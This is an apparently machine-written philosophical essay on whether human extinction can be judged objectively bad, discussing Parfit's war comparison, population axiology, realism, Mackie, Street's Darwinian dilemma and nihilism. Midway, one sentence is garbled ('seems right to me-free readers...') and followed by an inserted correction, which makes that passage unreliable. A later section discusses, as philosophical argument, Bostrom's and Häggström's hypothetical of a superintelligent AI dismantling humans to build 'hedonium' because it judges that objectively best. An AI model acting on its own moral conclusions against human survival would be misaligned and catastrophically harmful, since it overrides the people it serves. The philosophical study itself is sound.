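# Whether human extinction and other outcomes can be judged good or bad objectively, and how the judge's standpoint matters

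## What would it mean for extinction to be objectively bad?

Human extinction would be the death of the last human being. Two branches of philosophy bear on whether that would be bad. Value theory studies which outcomes are better than others, and so how extinction compares with other disasters. Metaethics is about what people are doing when they make such judgements, and whether the judgements can be true. Finneron-Burns observed in *‘Humanity’* (2024) that many philosophers assume extinction would be bad and move straight to ways of avoiding it. Others ask whether it would be bad, and why.

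The best-known argument that extinction would be far worse than any lesser catastrophe comes from the end of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone is very much greater.

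Parfit's reason was the amount of time at stake. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 1% of humanity survives, civilised history so far may be only a tiny fraction of the total, and extinction would prevent all the rest. He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction prevents. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would point instead to the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements probably lie in future centuries.

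### Two ways to rank the outcomes

In this literature, an outcome is a complete way the world's history might go. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares histories that share the actual past but differ in whether humans go extinct by some future date. A theory of which outcomes are better than others is called an axiology, and it need not determine what anyone ought to do. Greaves argued in *Population axiology* (2017) that someone who thinks promises and rights limit the pursuit of good outcomes still needs some account of which outcomes are good.

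Two kinds of axiology matter most for Parfit's comparison. On the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total welfare, which is the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average lifetime welfare. Zero welfare is usually the level at which a life becomes worth living, so every new life above that level makes the outcome better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Greaves quotes, expressed the idea behind this view: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

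A little algebra shows how much the choice matters. Let *L* be the welfare that the people alive when war breaks out would have had in the rest of their lives, and *F* the welfare of everyone who would come later. Suppose that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild, so that *F* is the same as under peace, and ignore the suffering of the dying. The 99% war then removes 0.99*L* of welfare, and killing the remaining 1% removes a further 0.01*L* + *F*.

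On the total view, the step from the 99% war to extinction is worse than the 99% war itself whenever *F* is greater than 0.98*L*. With a billion years ahead, a steady population and lives worth living, *F* would be millions of times larger than *L*. On a person-affecting view, *F* doesn't count, at least if we assume that bringing people into existence does not benefit them, because people who never exist cannot be worse off. The 99% war is then 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction, which is roughly the ordinary opinion that Parfit set out to correct.

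The sign of *F* matters as well as its size. If future lives were on balance bad, their absence would be a gain on the total view, and if *F* fell below −0.01*L*, the total war would be better than the 99% war. Late in life, Parfit returned to the question of whether the good in all future history will outweigh the bad. He believed our descendants "might" make the future very good, but Mogensen describes his discussion as brief and inconclusive.

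Parfit used an example to argue against person-affecting views. A community buries nuclear waste because doing so will raise its standard of living for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. These victims would never have existed under the safer policy, because the choice of energy policy changed who met whom and when people had children. Their lives, though short, are worth living, so the policy is worse for no one. Parfit argued that the policy still clearly has a bad effect, so an effect can be bad without being bad for anyone.

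This seems right to me-free readers of many persuasions, but it does less for his claim about extinction than one might hope.

 

*Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The argument is persuasive, but it does less for his claim about extinction than one might hope."*

Parfit replaced the person-affecting view with the principle that, if the same number of people live either way, an outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than others would have been in their place. Extinction changes the number of people who live, so someone can condemn burying the waste and still doubt that *F* counts. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory to cover such cases, and Greaves reports a series of proofs that no axiology can satisfy every intuition people have about them. For example, the total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is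 better than any smaller population of very happy people.

### Three senses of "objective"

None of this settles whether the ranking, whichever it is, is objective, and the word has at least three senses in this debate.

Calling extinction objectively bad may mean that it would be bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that, but its $1,000 value depends on us. Badness can be objective in this sense and still depend on minds. If extinction is bad because it hurts people, its badness depends on their pain, but it need not depend on anyone's view of that pain. In 1984, Parfit used "objective" more loosely, for an ethics that can make true claims, and a claim can be true even if its truth depends on our attitudes.

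"Objective" can also mean that the correct ranking of outcomes is the same for every evaluator. Value of this kind is called agent-neutral. If value is instead evaluator-relative, the correct ranking of the same outcomes can differ from person to person.

The word may instead describe the content of the ranking, which is impartial if it gives equal weight to everyone's interests, whoever they are and whenever they live. Presentism, the view that only people who exist now matter, fails this test, and Greaves classes it as "non-impartial". She gives the example of a choice between two futures with equally many people, none of them yet alive. Everyone has a blissful life in one future and a hellish life in the other. A presentist has to call the two futures equally good, which Greaves considers absurd.

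The three senses come apart:

| Position | True whatever anyone thinks or feels? | Same ranking for every evaluator? | Equal weight to everyone's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expressivist utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Realist egoist | Yes | No | No |
| Realist presentist | Yes | Only among contemporaries | No |

An expressivist thinks that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Those attitudes can still be impartial. An expressivist can oppose every loss of welfare in proportion to its size, whichever century it occurs in, and just as firmly when other people do not mind it.

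Egoism is the reverse case. Parfit examined the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself or herself, and noted that it is meant to apply even to people who know the facts, think clearly and have no wish to favour themselves. The theory is about reasons, but it can easily be extended to outcomes by having each person rank histories by how well they go for that person. A child would then be right to judge extinction forty years from now a disaster, and a man of ninety would be right to be indifferent to it. Proving that there are attitude-independent facts about value would therefore not settle whether extinction is bad, or for whom.

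### What each metaethical view makes of the judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a remark by Crispin Wright that a philosopher who announces herself a realist about ethics has, for most audiences, done little more than clear her throat. The labels do vary from author to author. Applied to the sentence "extinction would be bad", they come to roughly this:

- A moral realist thinks that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and that this one may be among them.
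- An error theorist thinks that the sentence aims to state a fact and fails, because nothing has the property of badness, much as an atheist thinks that "God loves you" fails.
- An expressivist thinks that the sentence voices disapproval of extinction and does not describe anything.
- A subjectivist thinks that the sentence reports the speaker's own attitude, and so is true if the speaker does disapprove of extinction.
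- A constructivist thinks that the sentence is true if people who reasoned in the right way, or chose under fair conditions, would arrive at principles that condemn extinction.
- A relativist thinks that the sentence is true or false only relative to some person or group, and may be true when one speaker utters it and false when another does.

Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. It includes error theory, expressivism, subjectivism and forms of constructivism on which reasoning creates value instead of discovering it. An anti-realist need not be a sceptic. A subjectivist can know that extinction would be bad, just as a jeweller can know the price of a diamond.

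Relativism does not belong on that list, though people often put it there. Its opposite is absolutism, the view that moral truths hold without reference to any person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that different duties apply to different castes and that this is an objective fact about the universe. Such a person is both a relativist and a realist. Similarly, one could believe that extinction is bad relative to human beings but not relative to other creatures, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks.

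### Sorting views by their verdict

Émile Torres instead classifies views by what they conclude about extinction. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it brought suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether anything else makes extinction good or bad.

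Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is another source of badness, beyond the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time. Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, claims that it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn any killing to bring this about.

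These views differ most clearly when extinction is peaceful. Suppose that everyone freely decides not to have children and the last generation lives out its life in comfort. For an equivalence theorist, nothing bad has happened. A further-loss theorist may see a loss greater than any war has caused, while a pro-extinctionist would see an improvement. Parfit's view of the 99% and 100% wars makes him clearly a further-loss theorist. Further-loss theorists disagree about what the loss consists in. Some count not only the welfare of future lives but also a value that humanity has in itself. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) argues against adding that value.

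This classification leaves metaethical questions open. A realist and an expressivist can both hold a further-loss view and agree about every possible catastrophe, while two realists can disagree about all of them. Only the error theorist does not fit naturally into it, since someone who thinks nothing is bad cannot consistently say that Going Extinct is bad.

Most writers on the value of survival also set aside the metaethical question and decide at the outset whether the ranking is the same for everyone. Mogensen explicitly assumes that the good is agent-neutral and reflects no particular individual's perspective. For simplicity, he also gives similar harms and benefits the same weight for every being that matters morally. Greaves likewise looks for a single ordering of outcomes, and says it is arguably a serious fault in a theory if its ranking of two outcomes depends on which of them is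 actual. These are sensible assumptions for population ethics, and an expressivist can make them as easily as a realist. But they can't be used to answer someone who thinks that peace, the 99% war and the total war might rank differently for a parent, a stranger and an observer with no human ties, because that person rejects the assumption of a single ranking.

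## Are there facts about value that could make extinction bad?

Parfit thought that some things are bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. He defended this view at greatest length in *On What Matters* (2011, 2017). His main example is pain, for which the claim is hardest to deny. It takes several more steps to argue that extinction is bad in the same way.

### From agony to extinction

Parfit's opponents in this argument are subjectivists about reasons. They think that all of a person's reasons come from that person's desires, or from the desires that he or she would have after informed deliberation. (This is a theory about reasons for acting and wanting. The subjectivist of the previous section had a theory about what moral sentences report.)

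The argument against subjectivism starts from the claim that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony. Suppose someone has no desire to avoid it, and would still have none after thinking it through with all the facts. If subjectivism is true, this person has no reason to want to avoid future agony. That contradicts the first claim, so subjectivism is false.

Parfit illustrated the case with a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that he will hate it when Tuesday comes. If his reasons depend on what he now wants, his choice is sensible. Parfit thought this absurd, because what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it on any day.

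A subjectivist can accept that result, holding that the man would be very odd, and that no one could argue him out of his indifference, but that he wouldn't be mistaken. Parfit had no proof to the contrary. He held that we see the truth about agony by rational intuition, much as we see that 1 + 2 = 3 once we have the concepts. His argument will therefore be compelling mainly to readers who share that intuition.

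Suppose that it works. It gives each person a reason to avoid his or her own agony. To reach the conclusion that extinction is bad, a realist needs at least five more premises:

1. A premise about impartiality: everyone has a reason to want anyone's agony not to happen, whoever the sufferer is.
2. A premise about goods: some things, such as happiness or knowledge, are good in the same objective way that agony is bad.
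3. A premise about compensation: enough of these goods in some lives can outweigh the suffering in others.
4. A premise about population: an outcome is worse for lacking good lives, even though no one exists to miss them.
5. A premise about how the future will go: if humanity survives, there will be more good than bad, and a better balance than if something else took our place.

If we add impartiality, the agony argument implies that a nuclear war would be bad because of what its victims would suffer, but not that a peaceful extinction would be bad if the last generation died in comfort. If anything, it counts in favour of a peaceful extinction, since no one would be left to feel agony.

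Let *G* be the happiness and *B* the suffering of everyone who would come later, measured on one scale. Let *w* be the weight we give to happiness that is lost because the people who would have enjoyed it never exist. On the total view, *w* is 1. Many people believe that we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, which makes *w* zero. A peaceful extinction changes the value of the outcome by *B* − *wG*, so it is bad only if *w* is greater than *B*/*G*. If the future would hold four times as much happiness as suffering, *w* must be more than a quarter for extinction to be bad. If *w* is zero, any future suffering makes peaceful extinction an improvement.

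The agony argument gives us a reason to count *B*, but it doesn't establish *w* or how large *G* will be. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, lists some of the questions one would have to answer before calling human survival good in the long run, including which animals matter morally, whether people will stop farming animals in misery, whether we will spread wildlife to other planets, whether digital minds can suffer, and whether another civilisation would eventually replace ours and do better or worse. Most of these are ordinary questions of fact, so a realist who is right about agony and *w* could still reach the wrong verdict on extinction because of a mistake about digital minds.

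### Mackie's argument from queerness

All this assumes that there can be facts of the kind Parfit had in mind, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie denied in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). One of his two arguments was from moral disagreement. The other, which he called the argument from queerness, has a metaphysical part and an epistemological part.

Mackie's metaphysical objection is that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Just recognising one would place a demand on a person, whatever that person wanted, and nothing in physics or biology is like that. Mackie was also puzzled about how values could be tied to ordinary facts. Suppose that the last human being has died and the cities are empty. A realist thinks this situation has a further feature, its badness, and has to explain how the two are connected. Mackie's epistemological objection is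 that we would need a special faculty to detect objective values, since we can't see them, measure them or infer them from what we see and measure. He thought it simpler to suppose that we project our own wants and demands onto the world and then mistake them for something we found there.

Parfit replied that Mackie had imagined the wrong sort of thing. There are prime numbers greater than 100, but this truth doesn't require primes to exist anywhere in space or time, and Parfit thought the question of whether numbers "really" exist in some deeper sense was too unclear to have an answer. Truths about reasons could be like that. He called his position "non-realist" to separate it from the Platonic picture, although he is a realist on the definition used here. He also denied that reasons must move everyone who knows about them. The agony an act would cause matters just as much even if a psychopath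 who knows about it doesn't care.

This answers part of the metaphysical worry, though philosophers who think that every truth must be about something real will suspect Parfit of claiming normative truths without accepting the reality they require. It does less to answer the worry about how we could know such truths. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist whom Parfit had criticised, raised this worry when he reviewed the first two volumes in the London Review of Books. Parfit held that we respond to normative truths, as to mathematical ones, in a way that isn't causal. Gibbard could see roughly why evolved creatures would get geometry right, since carpenters who get it wrong spoil their work, but he couldn't see how matching the facts about reasons would figure in a similar explanation.

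Realists also compare reasons for action with reasons for belief. Fossils give us a reason to believe that there were dinosaurs, whether or not we would like it to be true. If objective reasons are too strange to exist, this one can't exist either. Philosophers call this kind of reply a "companions in guilt" argument, because it claims that anyone who rejects moral reasons on these grounds must reject reasons for belief too. This is a particular problem for people who accept Mackie's conclusion, since they presumably think that his argument is a reason to believe it.

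An anti-realist can answer that reasons for belief are not strange in the way objective value is supposed to be. Calling fossils a reason to believe in dinosaurs may only mean that, given the fossils, dinosaurs very likely existed, and likelihood is not strange. Philosophers disagree about whether this captures everything we mean by a reason to believe. But even if it doesn't, and the realist is right that objective reasons are not too strange to exist, we still don't know which ones there are. For example, someone can be certain that fossils are a reason to believe in dinosaurs but deny that happy lives that never happen are a reason for anything.

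### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) gives a sharper version of Gibbard's worry about evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that realists can't explain how the forces that shaped our values are related to evaluative truths that are independent of our attitudes, even the attitudes we would have on reflection.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think that their children's survival is good and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A creature with the opposite attitudes would have attacked its young and left few descendants. Street thinks we inherit basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than whole moral judgements. Chimpanzees seem to share such tendencies, and our considered judgements grow out of them. If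 we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they should kill another male's offspring. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care about our own survival only so far as it was useful to the community. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on their being roughly right.

One option for realists is to say that selection shaped our values without any relation to the evaluative truth. Our values would then match that truth only by luck. Realists may reply that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection always tests some evaluative judgements against others, so if selection has distorted all of them, it has also distorted the ones we use to test the rest.

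Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. The rival hypothesis is that valuing their children helped our ancestors to reproduce simply because it led them to look after those children, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. This explains the same facts more clearly and without independent evaluative truths. Street concludes that we should give up realism but keep our values. If what is valuable ultimately depends on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that our attitudes fit it.

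The dilemma applies especially strongly to extinction. If it were objectively true that our lineage ought to die out, perhaps because most of the lives in it contain more suffering than happiness, any ancestors who recognized this and acted on it would have left no descendants. We would therefore expect people today to be strongly attached to the survival of their line whether or not its survival is good, so the strength of that attachment is poor evidence that survival is good.

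This argument has a gap, because selection gave our ancestors a concern for their own offspring and kin, and none of them could save or end the species. Culture and reflection probably extended that concern to the survival of humanity. If Street is right about reflection, the extended concern has the same problem as the original, but if she is wrong, it may be better justified than the instinct it came from.

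### Can impartiality escape the dilemma?

Some realists think the dilemma proves too much, because the same reasoning would undermine realism about reasons for belief, since evolution shaped our sense of evidence too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, sets out this common response. Others try to show that realists can accept the evolutionary story. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have one tenable answer to Street if a particular normative claim is true and another if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had.

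David Enoch's similar reply assumes that survival is good. If it is, and if selection pushed us towards valuing whatever promotes survival, then our values could be roughly right without luck. That may be a fair answer to a general sceptic, but it doesn't help here because the dispute is about whether survival is good.

A more promising approach is to find an evaluative belief that selection can't explain. Parfit suggested the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) build a defence of objective ethics on it in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. Their principle of universal benevolence, taken from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is that each of us ought to give another individual's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller or less certain. Anyone who lived by this would have given food and effort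 to strangers and left fewer children, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured it directly. They think we came to believe it because we can reason. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, and creatures who can reason may be unable to avoid discovering some truths that don't help them.

Benevolence is probably not special in this respect. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that reuses their title, points out that selection would have favoured a mixture of self-interest and concern for kin rather than pure egoism or pure impartiality, so an egoist can claim the same immunity. Even so, Crisp has moved towards their side. He now finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness rather than less, since it could hardly be rational to waste value for nothing. This is very plausible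 when the same people exist either way, but the dispute about *w* is over whether anything is wasted when the extra happiness would belong to extra people.

The principle does not settle whether extinction would be bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it "tells us nothing about what this good may be". It requires us to weigh equal goods equally, but leaves open how much good and bad the future will contain and whether people who never exist have a good to be weighed. Two people who accept it can disagree completely about extinction if one expects the future to contain far more good than bad and the other expects the reverse. The principle does rule out giving extra weight to our own descendants because they are ours, and that partiality is probably the source of much of the ordinary horror at the end of the human line.

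Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, thinks the problem extends beyond our partiality. If any evaluative belief has an obvious evolutionary explanation, it is the belief that pain is bad, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would not have survived long. So if evolutionary explanations discredit our partiality, they discredit this belief too. We would still have the principle that everyone's good should be weighed equally, but we would have no idea what anyone's good consists in, and Parfit's argument from agony would lose its first premise.

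In reply, Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, distinguishes hating pain from believing that it is bad. A creature that already hates pain gains little from the belief. Selection may not have produced the hatred either. Perhaps injury did not hurt the earliest animals, and selection favoured those in which it happened to hurt because they already hated pain and so learned to avoid damage. The hatred would then still need explaining, and a realist can say that it is a response to how bad pain is. Bramble concedes that the debunking explanation succeeds if pain and the hatred of it evolved together, but he finds this unlikely because pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that no arbitrary sensation could. This argument relies on how pain strikes us, and Kahane could reply that pain would strike a creature shaped by selection in the same way.

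### Suspicion about the forecast

*Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (Buhler, 2025) makes a related argument about the view that we can and should improve the long-run future by reducing the risk of catastrophes such as extinction. Buhler argues that so many considerations bear on whether this does more good than harm that two well-informed experts could disagree purely because they weigh them differently. Their verdicts would then rest on intuitions that neither could support with further argument. These intuitions might be reliable, or they might come from an evolutionary pressure to favour having children and to be hopeful about the future. Buhler adds that having reason to distrust the belief that survival is good does not support the belief that it is bad.

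Street's dilemma applies only to realists, but at least part of Buhler's challenge applies to anti-realists too, because much of his doubt is about our ability to judge what the future will contain. How much suffering there will be in a thousand years is a matter of fact, and if evolution has made us too hopeful about it, realists and expressivists both have a problem.

There is little evidence that selection has made people optimistic about the far future. One commenter on the post objected that nobody has shown such optimism to be heritable or to have been selected for, and that evolutionary stories are easy to invent for any belief. Selection needed only to make people want sex and care for their infants. Many people also feel neutral about creating happy lives, which we wouldn't expect if selection had made us favour larger populations. Another commenter warned that if relying on judgement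 calls were enough to undermine a belief, we would have to give up believing in the external world. Buhler replied that he had claimed only that we should ask where these judgement calls come from. That seems reasonable, but it is more a question about optimism than an argument against it.

### Realism on the cheap

A realist might try to avoid these problems by claiming less, as Timothy Williamson does in *Good as Usual* (2025), which Clarke-Doane discusses in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). According to Williamson, properties are plentiful, and any meaningful normative predicate picks one out. Many normative claims are then true independently of our minds, and we know many of them, just as we know many other things that aren't expressed in the language of physics. On this view, realism about value requires little beyond a general view about properties.

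Williamson also responds to one of Street's examples, in which two communities use the word "good" for different natural properties. Street thinks that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes could determine whose use is right. Williamson asks why that should stop both communities from stating mind-independent truths, since they are just talking about different things.

Clarke-Doane accepts nearly all of this, and thinks it makes realism far less interesting than its defenders had hoped. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. There will be another property, which he calls ought-twin, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone could know every fact about both properties and still have to decide which to act on.

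His example carries over to extinction. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and it is true that survival would be good. Another community has a word, "good-twin", for a twin property, and it is equally true that extinction would be good-twin. Neither community is mistaken, and each can accept everything the other says. The first wants to deflect the asteroid and the second doesn't, and no further fact about goodness or goodness-twin will settle what they do.

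A realist could say that our property is the more natural of the two, just as "electron" marks a more natural category than "electron or cow". Clarke-Doane responds with an argument from the philosopher Matti Eklund that if one community's word for "tasty" happened to correspond to a chemical element, this would not show that its members had better taste in food. A realist could also reply that there is no gap, because knowing what one ought to do already involves settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means here. If it is another factual relation, it has a twin too. If it is a commitment or an intention, then something other than a fact has settled what to do.

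This argument may be too general, since it would also leave open whether to take one's hand off a hot stove. Few people who are certain that they ought, all things considered, to do something go on to wonder whether to do it. But the argument does show what an undemanding realism gives up. Mackie found objective values so strange because they would have authority over anyone who recognised them. Williamson's facts are less strange because they lack that authority.

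### What if the facts favour our disappearance?

Even if some facts about value don't depend on what we want, a realist might not like them. The best outcome could be one with no human beings in it.

This possibility comes up in a debate about artificial intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligent machine could reason about ethics, and so could be expected to drop a goal that required killing everyone. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that this argument requires three contested claims: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent who knows it will act on it. He doubts that all three are true. Even if they are, our safety depends on what the true morality implies about human extinction.

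Häggström discusses a case from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true, so the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The best use of matter would then be to make hedonium, Bostrom's name for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains produce far less, so a machine that knew the truth and acted on it would take us apart for materials. If machines didn't act on it of their own accord, their designers would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

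Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe is turned into hedonium, but the Milky Way is kept as a preserve where humans and other animals can flourish for billions of years. Although the preserve would take up only one galaxy and leave a hundred billion for pleasure, a strict hedonistic utilitarian couldn't accept it if there were any way to avoid it, because the Milky Way would by definition hold more pleasure as hedonium than as a home for us. Anyone who agrees to the preserve must care about something besides total pleasure, or have some doubt that hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

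On the total view, extinction would be an improvement if what replaced us was better, even if every human life were wonderful and *F* were enormous. The same reasoning makes extinction look terrible in Parfit's comparison of the two wars, where nothing replaces us.

Many people will reject hedonistic utilitarianism because it implies that humanity should be replaced, and they may be right to. Parfit's case against extinction allowed for goods other than happiness, such as science, art and justice. But rejecting the theory for this reason uses our conviction that humanity should survive as evidence, and Street argued that we would probably have that conviction whether or not it was true.

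The facts could also favour extinction with nothing to take our place, if the human future would contain more suffering than its happiness could make up for. Parfit never settled that question, but he ended the third volume of *On What Matters* hopefully, writing that life can be wonderful as well as terrible and that we will have more and more power to make it good. He thought some of our successors might create worlds that would have given everyone, even those who suffered most, "reasons to be glad that the Universe exists". He did not think that even these worlds would justify the earlier suffering.

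## If no value is objective, does extinction still matter?

Parfit believed that there are objective reasons. He argued that if there were no objective normative truths, nihilism would follow and nothing would matter. If he was right, then without objective value extinction would not be bad at all, and neither would the agony of people dying in a nuclear war. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), edited by the philosopher Peter Singer, collects replies from people Parfit had criticised.

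Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, approached the issue through a story that the philosopher R. M. Hare told about a young Swiss guest who had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that people use it to express concern, and that concern is always somebody's, so when someone says that nothing matters, we can ask "Whose concern?" The guest was in fact concerned about several things, and he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning.

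Parfit thought that Hare had cured the young man with a mistaken argument. Hare never reminded him that some things, such as suffering, do matter, because on Hare's view there is no such truth, only the fact that people care. Parfit believed that "matters" has another use, which Hare did not understand. In that use, extinction matters if we have decisive reasons to care about it, even if nobody does.

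### An argument for nihilism

Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, builds an argument out of one claim from each side:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Realists like Parfit accept that mattering means mattering objectively, but deny that nothing matters objectively. Most anti-realists accept that nothing matters objectively, but deny that mattering has to be objective. Only error theorists about all value accept both premises, and they must conclude that nothing matters. Kahane does not endorse the argument, but he thinks both premises have strong and independent support, so nihilism may be true.

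Kahane is unconvinced that people who doubt objective value can reject the second premise on the grounds that some things obviously matter. The premise is about what our words commit us to, and our confidence that suffering matters doesn't look like evidence about that. If anything, he thinks, that confidence is a reason to believe in objective value.

When people stopped believing in witchcraft, they stopped calling anyone a witch. But when physicists found that tables are mostly empty space, people kept calling tables solid, and they were right to, because they had only meant that a cup won't fall through. The argument for nihilism works only if "matters" is like "witch". The expressivist Simon Blackburn once argued that if error theorists would go on talking about value just as before, we should doubt that ordinary talk about value was ever in error. Kahane answers that someone who became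 convinced that he had the only mind in the world might also go on treating people as before, and this wouldn't show that we assume nothing about other people's minds when we talk about them. So how we would go on talking doesn't settle what we mean, and the second premise remains a disputed claim about language.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support letting humanity die out. Kahane distinguishes evaluative nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad, from practical nihilism, the view that we have no reasons to do, want or feel anything. If both are true, we have no reason to deflect an asteroid, but we also have no reason to leave it alone, to despair that nothing matters, or even to be indifferent.

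Many error theorists reject only moral facts. Mackie, and later Richard Joyce, thought we have good non-moral reasons to keep morality going because it is useful. Someone with this view denies that extinction would be morally bad, but can still say it would be bad for the people it killed, and that those people have every reason to prevent it.

### Reasons that come from what we care about

In her reply to Parfit, Street says he conflates the question of whether there are reasons with the question of whether any of them are independent of our attitudes. She thinks we all understand what a reason is without taking a side on the second question. In her view, a person's reasons depend on their evaluative attitudes and on ordinary facts.

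Suppose a woman wants her grandchildren to have grandchildren, and an asteroid is heading for Earth. On Street's view, she has a reason to want it deflected. She has this reason even if she hasn't heard of the asteroid and has never thought about extinction, so she can overlook her reasons or be wrong about them. But someone whose values, even when carefully worked out, don't favor deflecting the asteroid has no such reason.

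Singer is much closer to Parfit. He agrees that nothing would really matter without objective truths, but he also allows that we have a reason when something matters to us or to people we love. If so, a world without objective value would still contain reasons, and calling it nihilism seems an exaggeration.

Subjectivists can also tie value to a person's reflected preferences, meaning what the person would want after an idealised process of learning and deliberation. Michael Smith, another contributor to Singer's collection, analyses reasons in terms of what a fully informed and rational observer would desire. On the idealising view, people can be mistaken about what is good or bad. A man may be indifferent to extinction because he believes that nearly all human lives are miserable. If he would start to care once he learned that most people are glad to be alive, an idealising subjectivist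 can say that extinction is bad by his own standards, though he fails to see it.

### "Bad even if we all approved of it"

Most of us think that extinction would be bad even if we all came to approve of it. This looks like a problem for anyone who ties value to attitudes. Expressivists reply that this view is itself a moral judgement. Someone who holds it imagines a future in which everyone approves of extinction, and condemns extinction in that future from the attitudes she has now, which the imagined people need not share. The opposite claim, that extinction would be fine if we came to approve of it, is also a moral judgement, and an expressivist can reject it as callous.

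Blackburn calls this approach quasi-realism. Like other forms of expressivism, it begins with attitudes, but it tries to justify saying what realists say about moral truth. Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* presents the dispute as a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist. The realist begins by observing that some ethical views are right, and a quasi-realist wants to agree with that.

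His reply to Parfit, *All Souls Night*, starts with the probability that a particular horse will win this afternoon's race. Frequencies can make a general claim about probability true, such as a claim about how often philosophy books weigh more than two kilos. It is much less clear what could make a claim about a single race true. Yet people argue about the odds, change their minds for good reasons and think that some punters judge better than others. If we can do this without first finding a fact for the odds to match, perhaps we can also do it with the claim that extinction would be bad. The comparison is limited, because the race will be run and a punter who keeps giving long odds on winners will lose money, while nothing similar happens to someone who is wrong about the value of human survival.

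In Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism, thinking that extinction matters is, roughly, planning to give it weight when deciding what to do. People can plan for circumstances they will never be in, including ones in which they have stopped caring about extinction. If one person plans to prevent extinction whatever anyone feels about it, and another plans to prevent it only as long as people care about it, they disagree about what to do, although neither has described the world incorrectly.

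In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit claimed that he and Gibbard had resolved their main disagreements. Gibbard was willing to speak of irreducibly normative truths, provided this did not mean positing a separate realm that helps explain what happens. Parfit accepted that expressivism could explain much of our normative thinking, but he wanted Gibbard to add that when we tell one another to give weight to something, we also claim to be getting it right. An expressivist will readily say this, but the old disagreement returns when we ask whether anything makes us right besides the attitudes the expressivist started with.

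Street argues that quasi-realists who say there are independent normative truths face the same Darwinian dilemma as realists. Blackburn denies this, and quasi-realists do seem to have a reply. On their view, to call a moral truth independent is to refuse to let our approval decide the matter, and nobody needs a special faculty to do that. But the reply works only if talk of independence means nothing more than this, and in that case quasi-realists have less than Parfit wanted.

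### Would Parfit have wasted his life?

Parfit said that if his view of normative truth was false, he, Sidgwick and the philosopher W. D. Ross "would have wasted much of our lives". In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder argues that Parfit has not wasted his life, using three premises, none of them about metaethics. They are that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was one of the last century's most important contributions to ethics, that progress in ethics is one of the things that matter most, and that nobody who makes such a contribution to one of the things that matter most has wasted his life.

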